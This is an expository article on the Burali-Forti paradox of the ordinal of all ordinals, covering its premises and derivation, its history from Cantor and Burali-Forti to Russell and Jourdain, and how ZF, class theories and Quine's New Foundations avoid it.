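# The Burali-Forti paradox of the ordinal of all ordinals

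## Ordinals and the argument that they have no total

The Burali-Forti paradox is a contradiction in the theory of ordinal numbers, which extend the count "first, second, third" beyond the finite. Every series of a certain kind has an ordinal that measures its length, and the ordinals arranged by size form such a series. The ordinal of this series would have to be larger than every ordinal, including itself. The paradox is named after the Italian mathematician Cesare Burali-Forti, who published an early version of the argument in 1897.

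### Well-orderings and their types

An ordering puts the members of a collection in a line, so that of any two different members one comes before the other. It is a well-ordering if every non-empty part of the collection has a first member. Three objects in a row are well-ordered. So are the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … in their usual order, since any non-empty collection of them has a smallest member. The integers in their usual order are not well-ordered, because the negative integers have no first member. The positive fractions are not either, because half of any positive fraction is a smaller positive fraction.

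Georg Cantor, the German mathematician who founded set theory, defined a well-ordering differently in 1897, in the second part of *The Founding of the Theory of Transfinite Numbers*. He required a lowest member and, for any part of the series with something beyond it, a member that comes immediately after it. He proved that the two definitions are equivalent. His version makes it easier to see that one can count along a well-ordering, starting with the first member and finding a next one after any run of members, even an endless run, as long as any are left.

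An isomorphism between two orderings is a one-to-one matching of their members that keeps the order. Two orderings have the same order type if they are isomorphic, meaning that such a matching exists. Ferrier's *Quantification and Paradox* (2018) gives the example of Socrates, Plato and Aristotle in order of birth. This ordering is isomorphic to 0, 1, 2 and to any other three things in a row, and its order type is 3. For finite collections, the order type adds no information beyond the number of members, because any two ways of lining up the same finite number of things are isomorphic.

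With infinite collections, the type depends on the arrangement. The natural numbers in their usual order have type ω (omega). Adding another object, say a star, after all of them gives type ω+1. The new series has a last member and the old one has none, so there is no order-preserving matching between them. Putting the star before 0 instead leaves the type as ω, because the star can be matched with 0, 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and so on. The even numbers followed by the odd numbers (0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …) have type ω+ω, though the members are the same as in the first series. The number 1 now has infinitely many members before it but none immediately before it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare draw ω as an endless row of strokes and ω+1 as an endless row followed by a single stroke.

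An ordinal is the order type of a well-ordering, or an object used in a theory to represent that type. *The Burali-Forti Paradox* (Forster 2023) explains ordinals as lengths of lists, an extension of the natural numbers. *What Russell Should Have Said to Burali-Forti* (Florio and Leach-Krouse 2017) introduces them as positions. The two descriptions agree if positions are counted from 0, since the object in position 3 then has a list of length 3 in front of it.

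A proper initial segment of a well-ordering consists of all the members that come before some given member. In the natural numbers, the segment before 4 is 0, 1, 2, 3. In the series of evens followed by odds, the segment before 1 is all the even numbers. One ordinal is smaller than another if a well-ordering of the first type is isomorphic to a proper initial segment of a well-ordering of the second. So 3 < ω < ω+1 < ω+ω.

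### Why a well-ordering cannot match its own beginning

The paradox turns on a lemma: no well-ordering is isomorphic to a proper initial segment of itself.

No well-ordering is isomorphic to the part of it that comes before one of its members. Suppose f were such an isomorphism, onto the part before x. Then f(x) comes before x, so f moves at least one member down. Because this is a well-ordering, there is a first such member, m. Since f(m) comes before m and f preserves order, f(f(m)) comes before f(m). So f also moves f(m) down, which contradicts the choice of m as the first member it moves down.

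Ferrier proves the lemma using Cantor's argument by repetition. If a series matches one of its segments, the same matching takes that segment to a smaller one, that one to a still smaller one, and so on without end. The members at which these segments break off would then form a part of the series with no first member.

The lemma allows a well-ordering to match some parts of itself. For example, adding 5 to each natural number matches the whole series with 5, 6, 7, …, and every member moves up. The lemma can fail without the well-ordering. Subtracting 1 from each integer up to and including 0 matches that series with the integers before 0. Every member moves down, but since the series has no first member, there is no first one that moves down.

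### Four premises

Write Ord for the collection of all ordinals. The argument needs four premises.

1. All ordinals together form a set.
2. The ordinals, ordered by size, are well-ordered, so any two can be compared.
3. Every well-ordered collection has an ordinal.
4. The ordinals below any ordinal α have order type α.

The usual reason for premise 1 is that "is an ordinal" is a definite condition, and it seems that one can always collect the things that meet a definite condition. Premise 3 is close to the whole purpose of ordinals. An ordinal is what isomorphic well-orderings have in common, and a well-ordering without one would have no length.

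Premise 4 is easy to check in small cases. The ordinals below 3 are 0, 1 and 2, which have type 3, and the ordinals below ω+1 are the natural numbers followed by ω, which have type ω+1. This too depends on starting the count at 0. If it started at 1, the ordinals below 3 would be 1 and 2, which have type 2. In general, we can label each member of a well-ordering of type α with the ordinal of the series of members before it, so the first member gets 0, the next gets 1, and so on. The ordinals smaller than α are by definition the types of these proper initial segments, so the labels are exactly the ordinals below α. Later members get larger labels, and by the lemma no two members share one. The labels therefore form a series isomorphic to the original, and its type is α.

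The first part of premise 2 is that any two ordinals are comparable. Take two well-orderings and pair a member of one with a member of the other whenever the parts before them are isomorphic. By the lemma, no member gets two partners. If both well-orderings had unpaired members, the parts before the first unpaired member of each would be isomorphic, so those two members would be paired. Every member of at least one well-ordering therefore has a partner, and either the two are isomorphic or one is isomorphic to a proper initial segment of the other. Cantor also proved this in 1897. The second part is that every non-empty collection of ordinals has a smallest member. *Well-orderings and ordinals*, a set of Cambridge course notes, gives a short argument. Pick any α in the collection. If α is not the smallest, the collection has members below α. The ordinals below α are well-ordered because their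 order is isomorphic to a well-ordering of type α, so one of those members is the smallest.

Ferrier proves premises 2 and 4 at length to make the contradiction harder to dismiss. Many textbooks follow John von Neumann and define an ordinal as the set of all smaller ordinals. Premise 4 then follows almost immediately from the definition, and a reader may suspect that the contradiction arises only because the concept is badly defined. If ordinals are simply the types of well-orderings, premise 4 is a fact about them that has to be proved, and the contradiction is harder to blame on the definition.

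MathWorld's *Burali-Forti Paradox* gives a shorter list of three premises, the last of which is that "the set B of all ordinals in natural order is well ordered". That wording assumes premise 1 without listing it separately, which is unfortunate because premise 1 is the one most set theorists reject.

### The contradiction

With the premises in place the derivation is short.

1. By premise 1 there is a set Ord of all ordinals, and by premise 2 it is well-ordered by size.
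2. By premise 3, Ord has an ordinal. Call it Ω.
3. Ω is an ordinal and Ord contains every ordinal, so Ω is a member of Ord.
4. The ordinals below Ω are therefore a proper initial segment of Ord, and by premise 4 their order type is Ω.
5. Ord also has order type Ω. So Ord is isomorphic to a proper initial segment of itself, which contradicts the lemma.

Mirimanoff gave the argument in this form in *The Antinomies of Russell and Burali-Forti* (1917). The last step amounts to Ω being smaller than itself (Ω < Ω).

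A shorter and better-known version uses Ω+1. Placing one object after all the members of Ord gives a well-ordering of type Ω+1, which is larger than Ω because Ord is a proper initial segment of the new series. But Ω+1 is an ordinal, so it is a member of Ord. Every member of Ord is smaller than Ω, because the ordinals below that member form a proper initial segment of Ord whose type, by premise 4, is that member. So Ω+1 is both larger and smaller than Ω. Burali-Forti's own paper contains both inequalities, in the passage that *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021) reproduces in English.

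The English mathematicians W. H. Young and G. C. Young thought this version confused. They objected that whoever has taken a set of type Ω has taken everything, so nothing remains to place at the end. Ferrier answers that one can begin instead with the ordinals below Ω, which also have type Ω, by premise 4, and do not include Ω itself. Placing Ω after them gives a series of type Ω+1. No extra object is even necessary. Moving 0 to the end of the natural numbers gives the series 1, 2, 3, …, 0, which has type ω+1, and the same move gives Ord the type Ω+1. So the objection does not affect the argument, and the five-step version does not use Ω+1 in any case.

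### The same steps on smaller collections

The argument produces no contradiction when applied to a collection that stops somewhere, such as {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. This is a well-ordered set whose ordinal is 5, but the third step fails because 5 is not a member. The ordinals below 5 do have type 5, as premise 4 requires, but they make up the whole collection rather than a proper initial segment of it, so this does not conflict with the lemma.

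The natural numbers behave in the same way, so infinity alone does not cause the paradox. Their ordinal is ω, which is not a natural number. Adding ω to the collection gives a larger collection whose ordinal is ω+1, which again lies outside it. In general, the ordinal of a collection that contains every ordinal up to some point is the first ordinal it leaves out.

The condition "every ordinal up to some point" matters here. The collection {3, 4, 5} has type 3 and contains 3, but this is not a contradiction, because the ordinals below 3 are missing from the collection and so are not a segment of it. The contradiction arises only for Ord, which contains all ordinals and so has no gaps and leaves no ordinal outside it to be its type.

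Mirimanoff found that the argument holds even under a stricter view of which ordinals exist. Let Ord be the collection of all the ordinals that do exist, however many there are. He reasoned that if an ordinal exists, so do all the smaller ones, so Ord still has no gaps and the five steps still work.

### Comprehension

Premise 1 looked obvious because it is a case of a much more general principle, comprehension: every condition determines a collection of exactly the things that meet it. Course notes from the University of Oxford give it as a formula, with one axiom for each condition φ:

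∃X ∀x (x ∈ X ↔ φ(x))

In words, there is a set X whose members are exactly the things that satisfy φ. If φ is "x is an even number", X is the set of even numbers. If φ is "x is an ordinal", X is Ord, and premise 1 needs no further defence.

Mirimanoff wrote that mathematicians had found it natural to believe that if individuals exist, their collection must exist as well. He compared this to the belief that the order of the terms never affects a sum. This is true of finite sums, and it was easy to assume the same of infinite ones until Dirichlet found series whose sums change when their terms are rearranged. Mirimanoff thought the paradox similarly showed that some individuals exist without their collection existing, and that the right question is under what conditions a collection does exist.

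Comprehension leads to a contradiction even without the ordinals. If φ is "x is not a member of itself", the result is Russell's paradox. So comprehension cannot justify premise 1. Premise 1 may still be true, since a narrower principle might provide a set of all ordinals, and some set theories do have one.

The lemma follows from the definition of a well-ordering in a few lines, leaving little to dispute, so every response to the paradox must give up or restrict one of the four premises. The standard remedy, in the words of Kerodon's *The Burali-Forti Paradox*, an entry in an online mathematics textbook, is to regard Ord as "too large" to form a set, so that its order type does not count as an ordinal. This drops premise 1 and restricts premise 3 to well-ordered sets. Anyone who wants to keep a set of all ordinals has to find the fault in premise 2, 3 or 4. Premises 2 and 4 have proofs,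 so rejecting either of them means rejecting a step in its proof.

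## Cantor, Burali-Forti and Russell, 1895 to 1905

Burali-Forti thought his argument was a proof. He taught at the military academy in Turin and had been an assistant to the logician Giuseppe Peano. In 1897 he set out to show that some order types cannot be compared. In his opening sentence, as translated in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Burali-Forti, Cesare* (2008), he said he wanted to find transfinite numbers a and b such that a is "neither equal to, nor less than, nor greater than b". He was trying to refute the first part of premise 2.

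Burali-Forti argued by reductio ad absurdum, deriving a contradiction from the opposite of what he wanted to prove. He defined order types in the usual way, by isomorphism, and then assumed that any two types are comparable. On that assumption the types form a single series, the series has a type Ω, and Ω+1 is both larger than Ω and not larger than Ω. He concluded that some types are not comparable and kept his other premises.

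### Perfectly ordered classes

Burali-Forti's result does not contradict Cantor's proof, published the same year, that any two ordinals are comparable. Burali-Forti was working with what he called "perfectly ordered" classes, which are not the same as Cantor's well-ordered sets.

In a well-ordering, any series of moves from one member to an earlier one ends after finitely many steps, no matter how many members each move skips. Florio and Leach-Krouse think that Burali-Forti misread this condition. He seems to have required only that the series end when each move goes to the member immediately before.

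An example shows how much weaker that condition is. Take a copy A of the natural numbers, and after it place endlessly many further copies C₁, C₂, C₃, and so on, with the copies in reverse order, so that the series reads A, …, C₃, C₂, C₁. Going back one place at a time from any member ends at the first number of its own copy, which has nothing immediately before it, so the series meets the weaker condition. But the first numbers of C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on form a part of the series with no first member, so the series is not a well-ordering.

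Comparability fails for this series, since neither it nor ω+ω is isomorphic to an initial segment of the other. The lemma that no well-ordering is isomorphic to a proper initial segment of itself fails for it too, since the part before C₁ is A, …, C₃, C₂, which is isomorphic to the whole. So Burali-Forti's conclusion is true of perfectly ordered classes, and Cantor's theorem is true of well-ordered sets, which are a narrower kind. Without the lemma, the five-step argument of the previous section cannot reach its contradiction.

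Burali-Forti noticed the mistake within the year and published a short note about it. According to *In the Footsteps of Julius König's Paradox*, a history of a later paradox about definability, he admitted that he had left out one of Cantor's conditions. He did not rework the proof, and left readers to find out which steps were still valid. He also stated in the note that every perfectly ordered set is well-ordered but that not every well-ordered set is perfectly ordered, which is backwards, as the example shows. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out this error in 1906 and blamed it on the translator or the printer.

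### Is the paradox in the paper?

Moore and Garciadiego argued in *Burali-Forti's paradox* (1981) that neither Burali-Forti nor Cantor created the paradox. They held that it arose gradually and became recognizable only in *The Principles of Mathematics*, which the English philosopher Bertrand Russell published in 1903. Rowe accepts in *On the Origins of Cantor's Paradox* (2023) that the paradox does not appear in Burali-Forti's paper.

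The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic* describes the same paper differently. In its account, Burali-Forti observed that if the class of all ordinals were linearly ordered, it would be well-ordered, and the contradiction of the five-step argument would follow. He could not have achieved his aim, but his argument showed that the class of all ordinals is "problematic at best".

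This version repairs the argument by using well-orderings where Burali-Forti had perfectly ordered classes, a change the lemma depends on. The rest of the disagreement is about the word "paradox". Moore, in *The roots of Russell's paradox*, reserves it for an argument that requires abandoning some basic premise of logic or mathematics. Comparability was not such a premise for Burali-Forti, who regarded it as an open question and thought he had answered it. By this standard his paper contains the two inequalities but no paradox, which seems the fairest description of it.

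### What Cantor knew, and when

Cantor had the argument in a better form but never published it. Sources differ about when he found it. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography states that he knew of the contradiction in 1895 and wrote to the mathematician David Hilbert about it in 1896. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives 1895. *Cesare Burali-Forti*, a page in the MacTutor online archive of the history of mathematics, states that Cantor discovered a similar paradox two years after Burali-Forti, which would be 1899.

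*In the Footsteps of Julius König's Paradox* traces both dates, 1895 and 1896, to a 1905 article by Felix Bernstein, a younger mathematician whose family knew Cantor's. More than two decades later, Bernstein also recalled that Cantor had written about the problem early in 1897 to Richard Dedekind, the other leading German theorist of infinite sets. When Dedekind didn't reply, Cantor sent Bernstein, then nineteen, to ask him in person. He said he found Dedekind almost in despair over the letter. Dedekind mentioned the visit when he wrote to Cantor in 1899, but only in connection with a different theorem.

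The letters to Hilbert that Rowe quotes are firmer evidence. Rowe dates the earliest to 29 September 1897, while *In the Footsteps of Julius König's Paradox* dates it to 26 September. The next is from 2 October. The letters rule out 1899 as the year of discovery, but they are consistent with 1895, which rests on Bernstein's testimony. Cantor told Hilbert that he had distinguished "absolute infinite" totalities from sets many years earlier, but he could have done so without having the proof.

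### The letters to Hilbert

The letters of 1897 are about alephs. An aleph is the cardinal number, or size, of an infinite well-ordered set. The smallest, ℵ₀, is the size of the set of natural numbers. At a meeting in Brunswick that September, Hilbert had asked Cantor whether every infinite cardinal is an aleph. The answer mattered because a set whose size is an aleph can be well-ordered, and nobody knew whether the real numbers could be.

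Cantor replied that the totality of all alephs is not a "finished" set (*fertig* in German). If it were, some aleph would come next after it in size. That aleph would both belong to the totality, which contains all alephs, and not belong to it. He used this to answer Hilbert. He argued that a finished set whose size was not an aleph would have parts of every aleph size, so it would contain the totality of all alephs. No finished set can do that, so he concluded that every infinite cardinal is an aleph and that the real numbers can be well-ordered.

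Hilbert was not convinced. He replied that it must be decidable whether any given thing is an aleph, and that a well-defined set requires no more than that, which is the comprehension principle again. Cantor answered that his theorem was about sets that are both well-defined and finished. A set is finished if one can think of all its elements as existing together, as one thing, without contradiction. He called the theorem "the most important and noble theorem of set theory". A year later, he was still explaining to Hilbert that treating the alephs as a finished set had led to a contradiction Hilbert had found.

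### The ordinals in 1899

Cantor gave the argument for the ordinals themselves in a letter to Dedekind in the summer of 1899. *In the Footsteps of Julius König's Paradox* dates the letter 28 July, and Rowe dates the long letter on this subject 3 August. Dedekind's reply mentions a letter of 3 August that he had read many times.

By then Cantor had replaced "finished" with "consistent". A multiplicity, his most general word for a collection, is consistent if one can think of all its elements together as one thing without contradiction. The sets are the consistent multiplicities. A multiplicity is inconsistent if assuming that all its elements exist together leads to a contradiction. Cantor used the letter Ω for the system of all ordinals itself, called Ord above. His argument, in the notation of the previous section, runs as follows.

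1. Ord, ordered by size, is well-ordered.
2. Cantor's ordinals began at 1, so he put 0 in front. Every number in the series is then the type of the numbers before it.
3. Suppose the series is consistent. Then it is a well-ordered set and has an ordinal, δ, which is greater than every number in the series.
4. The series contains all ordinals, so δ is in it, and δ is greater than δ.
5. So the series is inconsistent, and so is Ord.

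Including 0 in step 2 has the same effect as counting from 0 in the discussion of premise 4. Without it, only the numbers from ω onward would match the type of their predecessors.

Cantor kept premises 2 and 4, gave up premise 1, and restricted premise 3 to sets, so that Ord is well-ordered but has no ordinal. This is close to the remedy most set theorists now accept. However, Klement (2009), in *A New Century in the Life of a Paradox*, reports the historian Nicholas Griffin's view that Cantor saw no puzzle to solve. Cantor took the inconsistent collections as evidence of an absolute infinite beyond rational understanding, and he gave that absolute a religious meaning.

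In the letter to Dedekind, Cantor also used the result to improve his proof that every infinite cardinal is an aleph. Suppose V is an infinite collection whose size is not an aleph. Match one member of V with the first ordinal, another with the next, and so on. If V ran out at some ordinal, the matching would well-order V and its size would be an aleph. So V never runs out, and part of it corresponds one to one with all the ordinals. Cantor assumed that when two multiplicities match one to one, either both are sets or neither is. Since the multiplicity of all ordinals is inconsistent, meaning that it is not a set, this part of V is inconsistent too, and so is V. Hence every infinite set has an aleph as its size.

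The weak point in Cantor's proof is the step "and so on". Ernst Zermelo, who later edited Cantor's collected works, objected that Cantor had assumed one can pick new members one after another through a transfinite series of steps, as if the picking took place in time. Rowe quotes Zermelo's verdict that such attempts were "unsatisfying both intuitively and logically". In his own proof of 1904 that every set can be well-ordered, Zermelo relied on the axiom of choice, which provides all the choices at once. Cantor's proof is also awkward because he matched the whole of Ord with part of V immediately after arguing that Ord cannot be treated as one thing.

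### "Finished" is undefined

Hilbert came to accept that the alephs do not form a set, but the distinction still bothered him. He wrote in a private notebook that Cantor had left "finished" undefined and that this evil "becomes worse the more one thinks about it". In his examples, the system of all irrational numbers ought to count as finished, but the system of all sets that can be built from countable sets by two operations ought not to. The operations were forming all the functions from a set to itself and taking the union of a collection of sets. Cantor used both without restriction, and his definition gave no way to determine when the results stopped being finished.

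Dedekind had the same trouble, and told Cantor that he did not know what it meant for all the elements of a multiplicity to be together or not. The question mattered for his own work because his proof that infinite sets exist had used the totality of everything that can be an object of thought. Hilbert raised the objection at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Heidelberg in 1904, saying that Cantor's distinction lacked a precise criterion and so left room for subjective opinion.

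This objection is serious because failing to find a contradiction in a multiplicity does not show that it is consistent. Cantor was unsure how to establish that the real numbers form a consistent set, and in May 1899 he told Hilbert that he was inclined to take it as an axiom. Hilbert preferred to look for a proof. In his Paris lecture of 1900, he proposed that a system exists in mathematics if its axioms can be shown to be consistent, and he denied existence in this sense to the system of all alephs, for reasons few in the audience can have known.

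### Russell's way out and Jourdain's proof

Russell nearly reached the argument on his own. In a draft from November 1900, which Moore quotes, he doubted Cantor's claim that every set can be well-ordered. He added that if the claim is granted, the ordinals have "a perfectly definite maximum", the type of the series formed by all terms whatever. He had not yet heard of Burali-Forti's paper, and he did not think he had found a paradox. When he encountered the similar problem of a largest cardinal that winter, he attributed it to an error by Cantor.

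Russell's attitude had changed by 1903. The previous summer the German logician Gottlob Frege had told him that what is now called Russell's paradox threatened the whole of arithmetic. Peckhaus (1997), in *Russell's Paradox*, a review of a book by Garciadiego, thinks Frege's reaction convinced Russell that he had found something extraordinary. In *The Principles of Mathematics* Russell treated the largest ordinal as a contradiction that needed an answer, and he credited Burali-Forti with discovering it.

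According to Florio and Leach-Krouse, Russell restated Burali-Forti's argument with Cantor's definition of a well-ordering, apparently without noticing that Burali-Forti had used another. Russell accepted Cantor's proof that any two ordinals are comparable, so he could not accept Burali-Forti's conclusion. He also accepted that every initial segment of the series of ordinals is well-ordered, but he thought the series as a whole might not be. In that case the series need not have an ordinal, and the contradiction does not arise.

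Like Burali-Forti, Russell treated the argument as a reductio. But Burali-Forti had used it to settle a question he thought was open, while Russell used it against a claim he found intuitive and had no reason to doubt apart from the contradiction.

This way out failed in 1904, when the English mathematician Philip Jourdain proved that the ordinals are well-ordered. Russell had already conceded that the segment before each ordinal is well-ordered, and the short proof given earlier under premise 2 needs only that. If a series is well-ordered up to every point, the whole series is well-ordered.

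Jourdain's proof established the second part of premise 2, as Cantor's had established the first. Russell then had to look for the fault elsewhere, and by 1905 he was considering limits on which conditions determine a collection. In the same year Poincaré, who distrusted transfinite numbers, presented it as an antinomy that Burali-Forti had proved some ordinals are not comparable while Cantor had proved that they all are. The two theorems do not conflict, because Burali-Forti's concerns perfectly ordered classes and Cantor's concerns well-ordered ones. But Jourdain's proof allowed the contradiction to be derived from Cantor's definition alone, so Burali-Forti's mistake no longer offered a way to avoid it.

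## How set theories and type theory block the argument

After Jourdain's proof, anyone who accepted ordinary mathematical reasoning had to look for the fault in premise 1 or premise 3, and most set theorists and type theorists have found it there. The American philosopher W. V. Quine instead devised a set theory that keeps both premises and restricts the reasoning behind premise 4.

### Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory

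Zermelo published a list of axioms for sets in 1908. With later additions, it became Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation for mathematics today. ZF replaces comprehension with the axiom of Separation, under which, for any set A and any condition, there is a set of exactly those members of A that meet the condition. For example, we can use Separation to form the set of even numbers from the set of natural numbers. To form Ord this way, we would already need a set that contains every ordinal.

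ZF usually uses von Neumann's ordinals, in which each ordinal is the set of all smaller ones. So 0 is the empty set, 1 is {0}, 2 is {0, 1}, and ω is {0, 1, 2, …}. To avoid defining ordinals in terms of ordinals, the formal definition uses transitive sets, which contain every member of their members. A von Neumann ordinal is a transitive set that the membership relation well-orders. "α is smaller than β" then means that α is a member of β, and premise 4 follows immediately.

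The paradox becomes a proof that no set contains every ordinal.

1. Suppose some set does. By Separation, there is a set Ord of exactly the ordinals.
2. Every member of an ordinal is an ordinal, so Ord is transitive.
3. Membership well-orders the ordinals, so it well-orders Ord.
4. Ord is therefore an ordinal, and so Ord is a member of Ord.
5. But no ordinal is a member of itself. In a well-ordering nothing comes before itself, so no member of an ordinal α is a member of itself. If α were a member of α, it would be an exception.
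6. So no set contains every ordinal.

ProofWiki's *Existence of Set of Ordinals leads to Contradiction* gives essentially this proof and describes the theorem as strictly a resolution of the paradox. The theorem refutes premise 1, which is not an axiom of ZF. If the axioms implied premise 1, ZF would be inconsistent.

Premise 3 holds for sets, but proving it for von Neumann's ordinals requires another axiom, Replacement. By Replacement, if a rule assigns one object to each member of a set, those objects form a set. Given a well-ordered set, we label each member with the von Neumann ordinal isomorphic to the part before it. If some member had no label, there would be a first such member, x. Everything before x has a label, and by Replacement those labels form a set. That set is transitive and well-ordered by membership, so it is an ordinal and can label x. Every member therefore has a label,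 and the set of all the labels is the ordinal of the whole well-ordered set.

Zermelo's original axioms did not include Replacement. They are enough to construct the series of even numbers followed by odd numbers, but not to prove that its length, the von Neumann ordinal ω+ω, exists. Forster (2007), in *Implementing Mathematical Objects in Set Theory*, notes that set theorists use von Neumann's ordinals wherever they have enough Replacement to assign one to every well-ordering.

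ZF rules out the set Ord of all ordinals, and it also rules out defining each ordinal as the set of all well-orderings of a given type. Such a set exists only for type 0. Even the one-member well-orderings are too many to form a set, since there is one for every object. ZF therefore uses a single representative of each type, and critics object that this only replaces the ordinals with stand-ins.

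### Hartogs's theorem

In 1915 Friedrich Hartogs used the same steps to prove that for every set A there is an ordinal that cannot be matched one to one with any subset of A.

1. Consider every way of well-ordering a part of A. These well-orderings form a set, because each consists of a part of A and some pairs of members of A, and ZF provides a set of all such combinations.
2. By Replacement, the ordinals of these well-orderings form a set, H.
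3. H has no gaps. If α is the type of a well-ordering of some part of A, any smaller ordinal is the type of an initial segment of it, which is also a part of A. So H is itself an ordinal.
4. If H fitted into A, the matching would well-order a part of A with type H. Then H would be a member of H, which is impossible.

If A has two members, its subsets have order types 0, 1 and 2, so H is {0, 1, 2}, which is 3. If A is the set of natural numbers, H is the first uncountable ordinal. The contradiction in the paradox rules out a set of all ordinals, but H contains only the order types of well-ordered subsets of A, so the same reasoning shows only that H is not one of those order types.

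The proof does not use the axiom of choice. Hartogs used the result to show that if, of any two sets, one can be mapped one-to-one into the other, then every set can be well-ordered. H cannot be mapped one-to-one into A, so under this assumption A can be mapped one-to-one into H, and A inherits a well-ordering from H.

### Proper classes

In ZF, a statement about "the ordinals" as a whole is shorthand for one about the condition of being an ordinal. Von Neumann-Bernays-Gödel (NBG) and Morse-Kelley set theory treat such collections as objects, and call any collection of sets a class. Some classes are sets. A class that is not a set is called a proper class, and it cannot be a member of anything. These theories restore a weaker form of comprehension, in which every condition of a suitable kind determines a class of all the *sets* that meet it.

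The two theories differ over which conditions are suitable. Forster (2026), in *Ordinals in Quine's ML and the Burali-Forti Paradox*, explains that a condition in NBG may refer to all sets but not to all classes. With that restriction, classes lead to no new theorems about sets. In ZF, Separation and Replacement are infinite lists of axioms, one for each condition or rule. The main benefit of classes is that they reduce each list to a single axiom. Morse-Kelley drops the restriction and is stronger.

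In both theories, Ord exists and is well-ordered. If it were a set, it would be an ordinal and the contradiction would follow, so it is a proper class. Premise 1 fails, and premise 3 holds only for sets. This formalizes what Cantor had said about inconsistent multiplicities.

The cost appears with the rearrangement that gave Ord the type Ω+1 earlier, which puts 0 after all the other ordinals:

1, 2, 3, …, ω, ω+1, …, 0

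This is a well-ordering, and NBG has a class of pairs that represents it. The part before 0 is isomorphic to Ord, since one can match 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and so on, and every infinite ordinal with itself. The new series is therefore longer than Ord by one place, and no ordinal is its order type. One can make a series twice as long as Ord by putting the ordinals that have no immediate predecessor first and all the rest after them. Ordinals are meant to express the lengths of well-orderings, but there are none to express how these differ. One cannot even collect these orderings into a class, because proper classes are not members of anything.

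Von Neumann used the fact that Ord is a proper class to derive the axiom of choice. In 1925 he proposed an axiom, now known as limitation of size, by which a class is proper exactly when its members can be paired one to one with all the sets. Since Ord is proper, the ordinals can be paired with the sets in this way. Ordering the sets by their ordinals well-orders the universe of sets, and therefore every individual set. The axiom of choice follows, because one can choose the first member of each nonempty set in this order.

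The proof of the axiom of choice from von Neumann's axiom does not pick members one after another, as Cantor's 1899 proof does, because von Neumann's axiom guarantees a one-to-one correspondence between any two proper classes. But it gives little independent support to the axiom of choice, since anyone who doubts that the universe can be well-ordered has the same reason to doubt that all proper classes are the same size.

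### New Foundations

Quine's New Foundations (NF) of 1937 has a set of all ordinals. It grew out of a theory in which sets come in levels. Level 0 contains individuals, level 1 sets of individuals, and level 2 sets of those sets, and so on. In that theory, "x is a member of y" makes sense only if y is exactly one level above x, and every mathematical object reappears at level after level. Quine dropped the levels and kept only a test on the conditions that define sets. A condition passes if it is stratified, which means that one can number its variables so that x and y get the same number wherever it contains "x = y", and y's number is one higher than x's wherever it contains "x is a member of y".

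In NF, every stratified condition determines a set. "x = x" is stratified, so there is a set of everything. "x is not a member of x" is not stratified, because x would need a number one higher than its own, so Russell's paradox does not arise.

An ordinal in NF is the set of all well-orderings isomorphic to a given one. This definition is stratified, so all the ordinals form a set. Forster shows that this set is well-ordered, so it has an ordinal, Ω. Premises 1, 2 and 3 hold, but the argument fails at its fourth step, which needs premise 4.

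The proof of premise 4 labels each member of a well-ordering with the ordinal of the part before it. For this labelling to be a set, the condition that pairs members with labels has to be stratified. Quine's definition of ordered pairs gives a pair the same number as the two things in it. If the members get the number 0, pairs of members also get 0. A well-ordering is a set of these pairs, so it gets 1, and an ordinal is a set of well-orderings, so it gets 2. The condition therefore pairs a member numbered 0 with a label numbered 2, but the two things in a pair must have the same number. So the condition is not stratified, and the proof of premise 4 fails.

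The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quine's New Foundations* describes what one can prove instead by replacing each member a of the well-ordering with {{a}}, the set whose only member is {a}. This raises the members by two levels, to the level of their labels, so the labelling now exists. (With the more common definition of ordered pairs, the gap is four levels, so one needs four pairs of brackets.) The ordinals below α therefore have the order type of the bracketed well-ordering, which specialists write T²(α).

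In ZF, replacing each a with {{a}} doesn't change the order type, because matching each a with {{a}} is an isomorphism. In NF, the condition for that matching is also unstratified, and some very large sets have no such matching. For small ordinals nothing changes, and the ordinals below 3 still have type 3. But the ordinals below Ω are a proper initial segment of Ord, so their type is smaller than Ω. Thus T²(Ω) < Ω, which is an odd theorem but not a contradiction.

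Because T² preserves order, applying it again gives T⁴(Ω) < T²(Ω), and so on without end. A well-ordering rules out such an endless descent. NF avoids a contradiction because the condition for collecting these ordinals is unstratified, so NF has no set of them that lacks a first member. Al-Johar (2020), in *Invariance under permutations as a semantic motivation for Stratification*, concludes that the paradox fails because the ordinals are not truly well-ordered, which places the fault in premise 2. Forster places it in premise 4. The two accounts are compatible because every non-empty *set* of ordinals in NF has a first member, so premise 2 holds inside the theory, but some collections of ordinals that are not sets have none.

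Stratification has other drawbacks. Mathematical induction works only for conditions that determine a set, and even a statement as simple as n < 2ⁿ looks unstratified. Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members fails for the set of everything. Ernst Specker proved in 1953 that the axiom of choice is false in NF.

### The contradiction in *Mathematical Logic*

To recover full induction, Quine added classes to NF in *Mathematical Logic* (1940) and let every stratified condition determine a set, even if the condition referred to all classes. He could then define the natural numbers as the things that belong to every class that contains 0 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. The definition is stratified, so these numbers form a set, and induction holds for any condition that determines a class.

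With this axiom, the paradox could be derived again. The axiom also provides a set of the ordinals of those orderings in which every non-empty *class* of members has a first member. Induction on such orderings works even for unstratified conditions, because any exceptions would form a class, and so there would be a first exception. Premise 4 can then be proved, so all four premises hold. The American logician J. Barkley Rosser worked out the contradiction in detail in *The Burali-Forti Paradox* (1942). He had written to Quine with his suspicion in late September, and Quine, who was busy, had asked him to look into it. Roger Lyndon, a former student of Quine's, found the same contradiction in October. He first thought he had made a mistake, and sent Quine the proof in December after failing to find one.

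The logician Hao Wang found the repair that Quine adopted in the second edition of 1951. Under it, a condition that determines a set may refer only to sets. The orderings in which every class has a first member still form a class, but no axiom makes that class a set. With this restriction, Quine could no longer prove from his axioms that there is a set of natural numbers with full induction. Forster thinks the episode also damaged the reputation of NF, which has no classes and was never affected.

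### The consistency of New Foundations

Avoiding the known derivation does not guarantee that NF is consistent, and the question of its consistency stayed open for more than eighty years. Ronald Jensen partly answered it in 1969 by proving the consistency of NFU, a variant that allows many different objects with no members. Holmes (2015), in *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent*, points out that NFU avoids the usual paradoxes in exactly the same way as NF. So Jensen's proof already showed that one can consistently keep a set of all ordinals by giving up premise 4.

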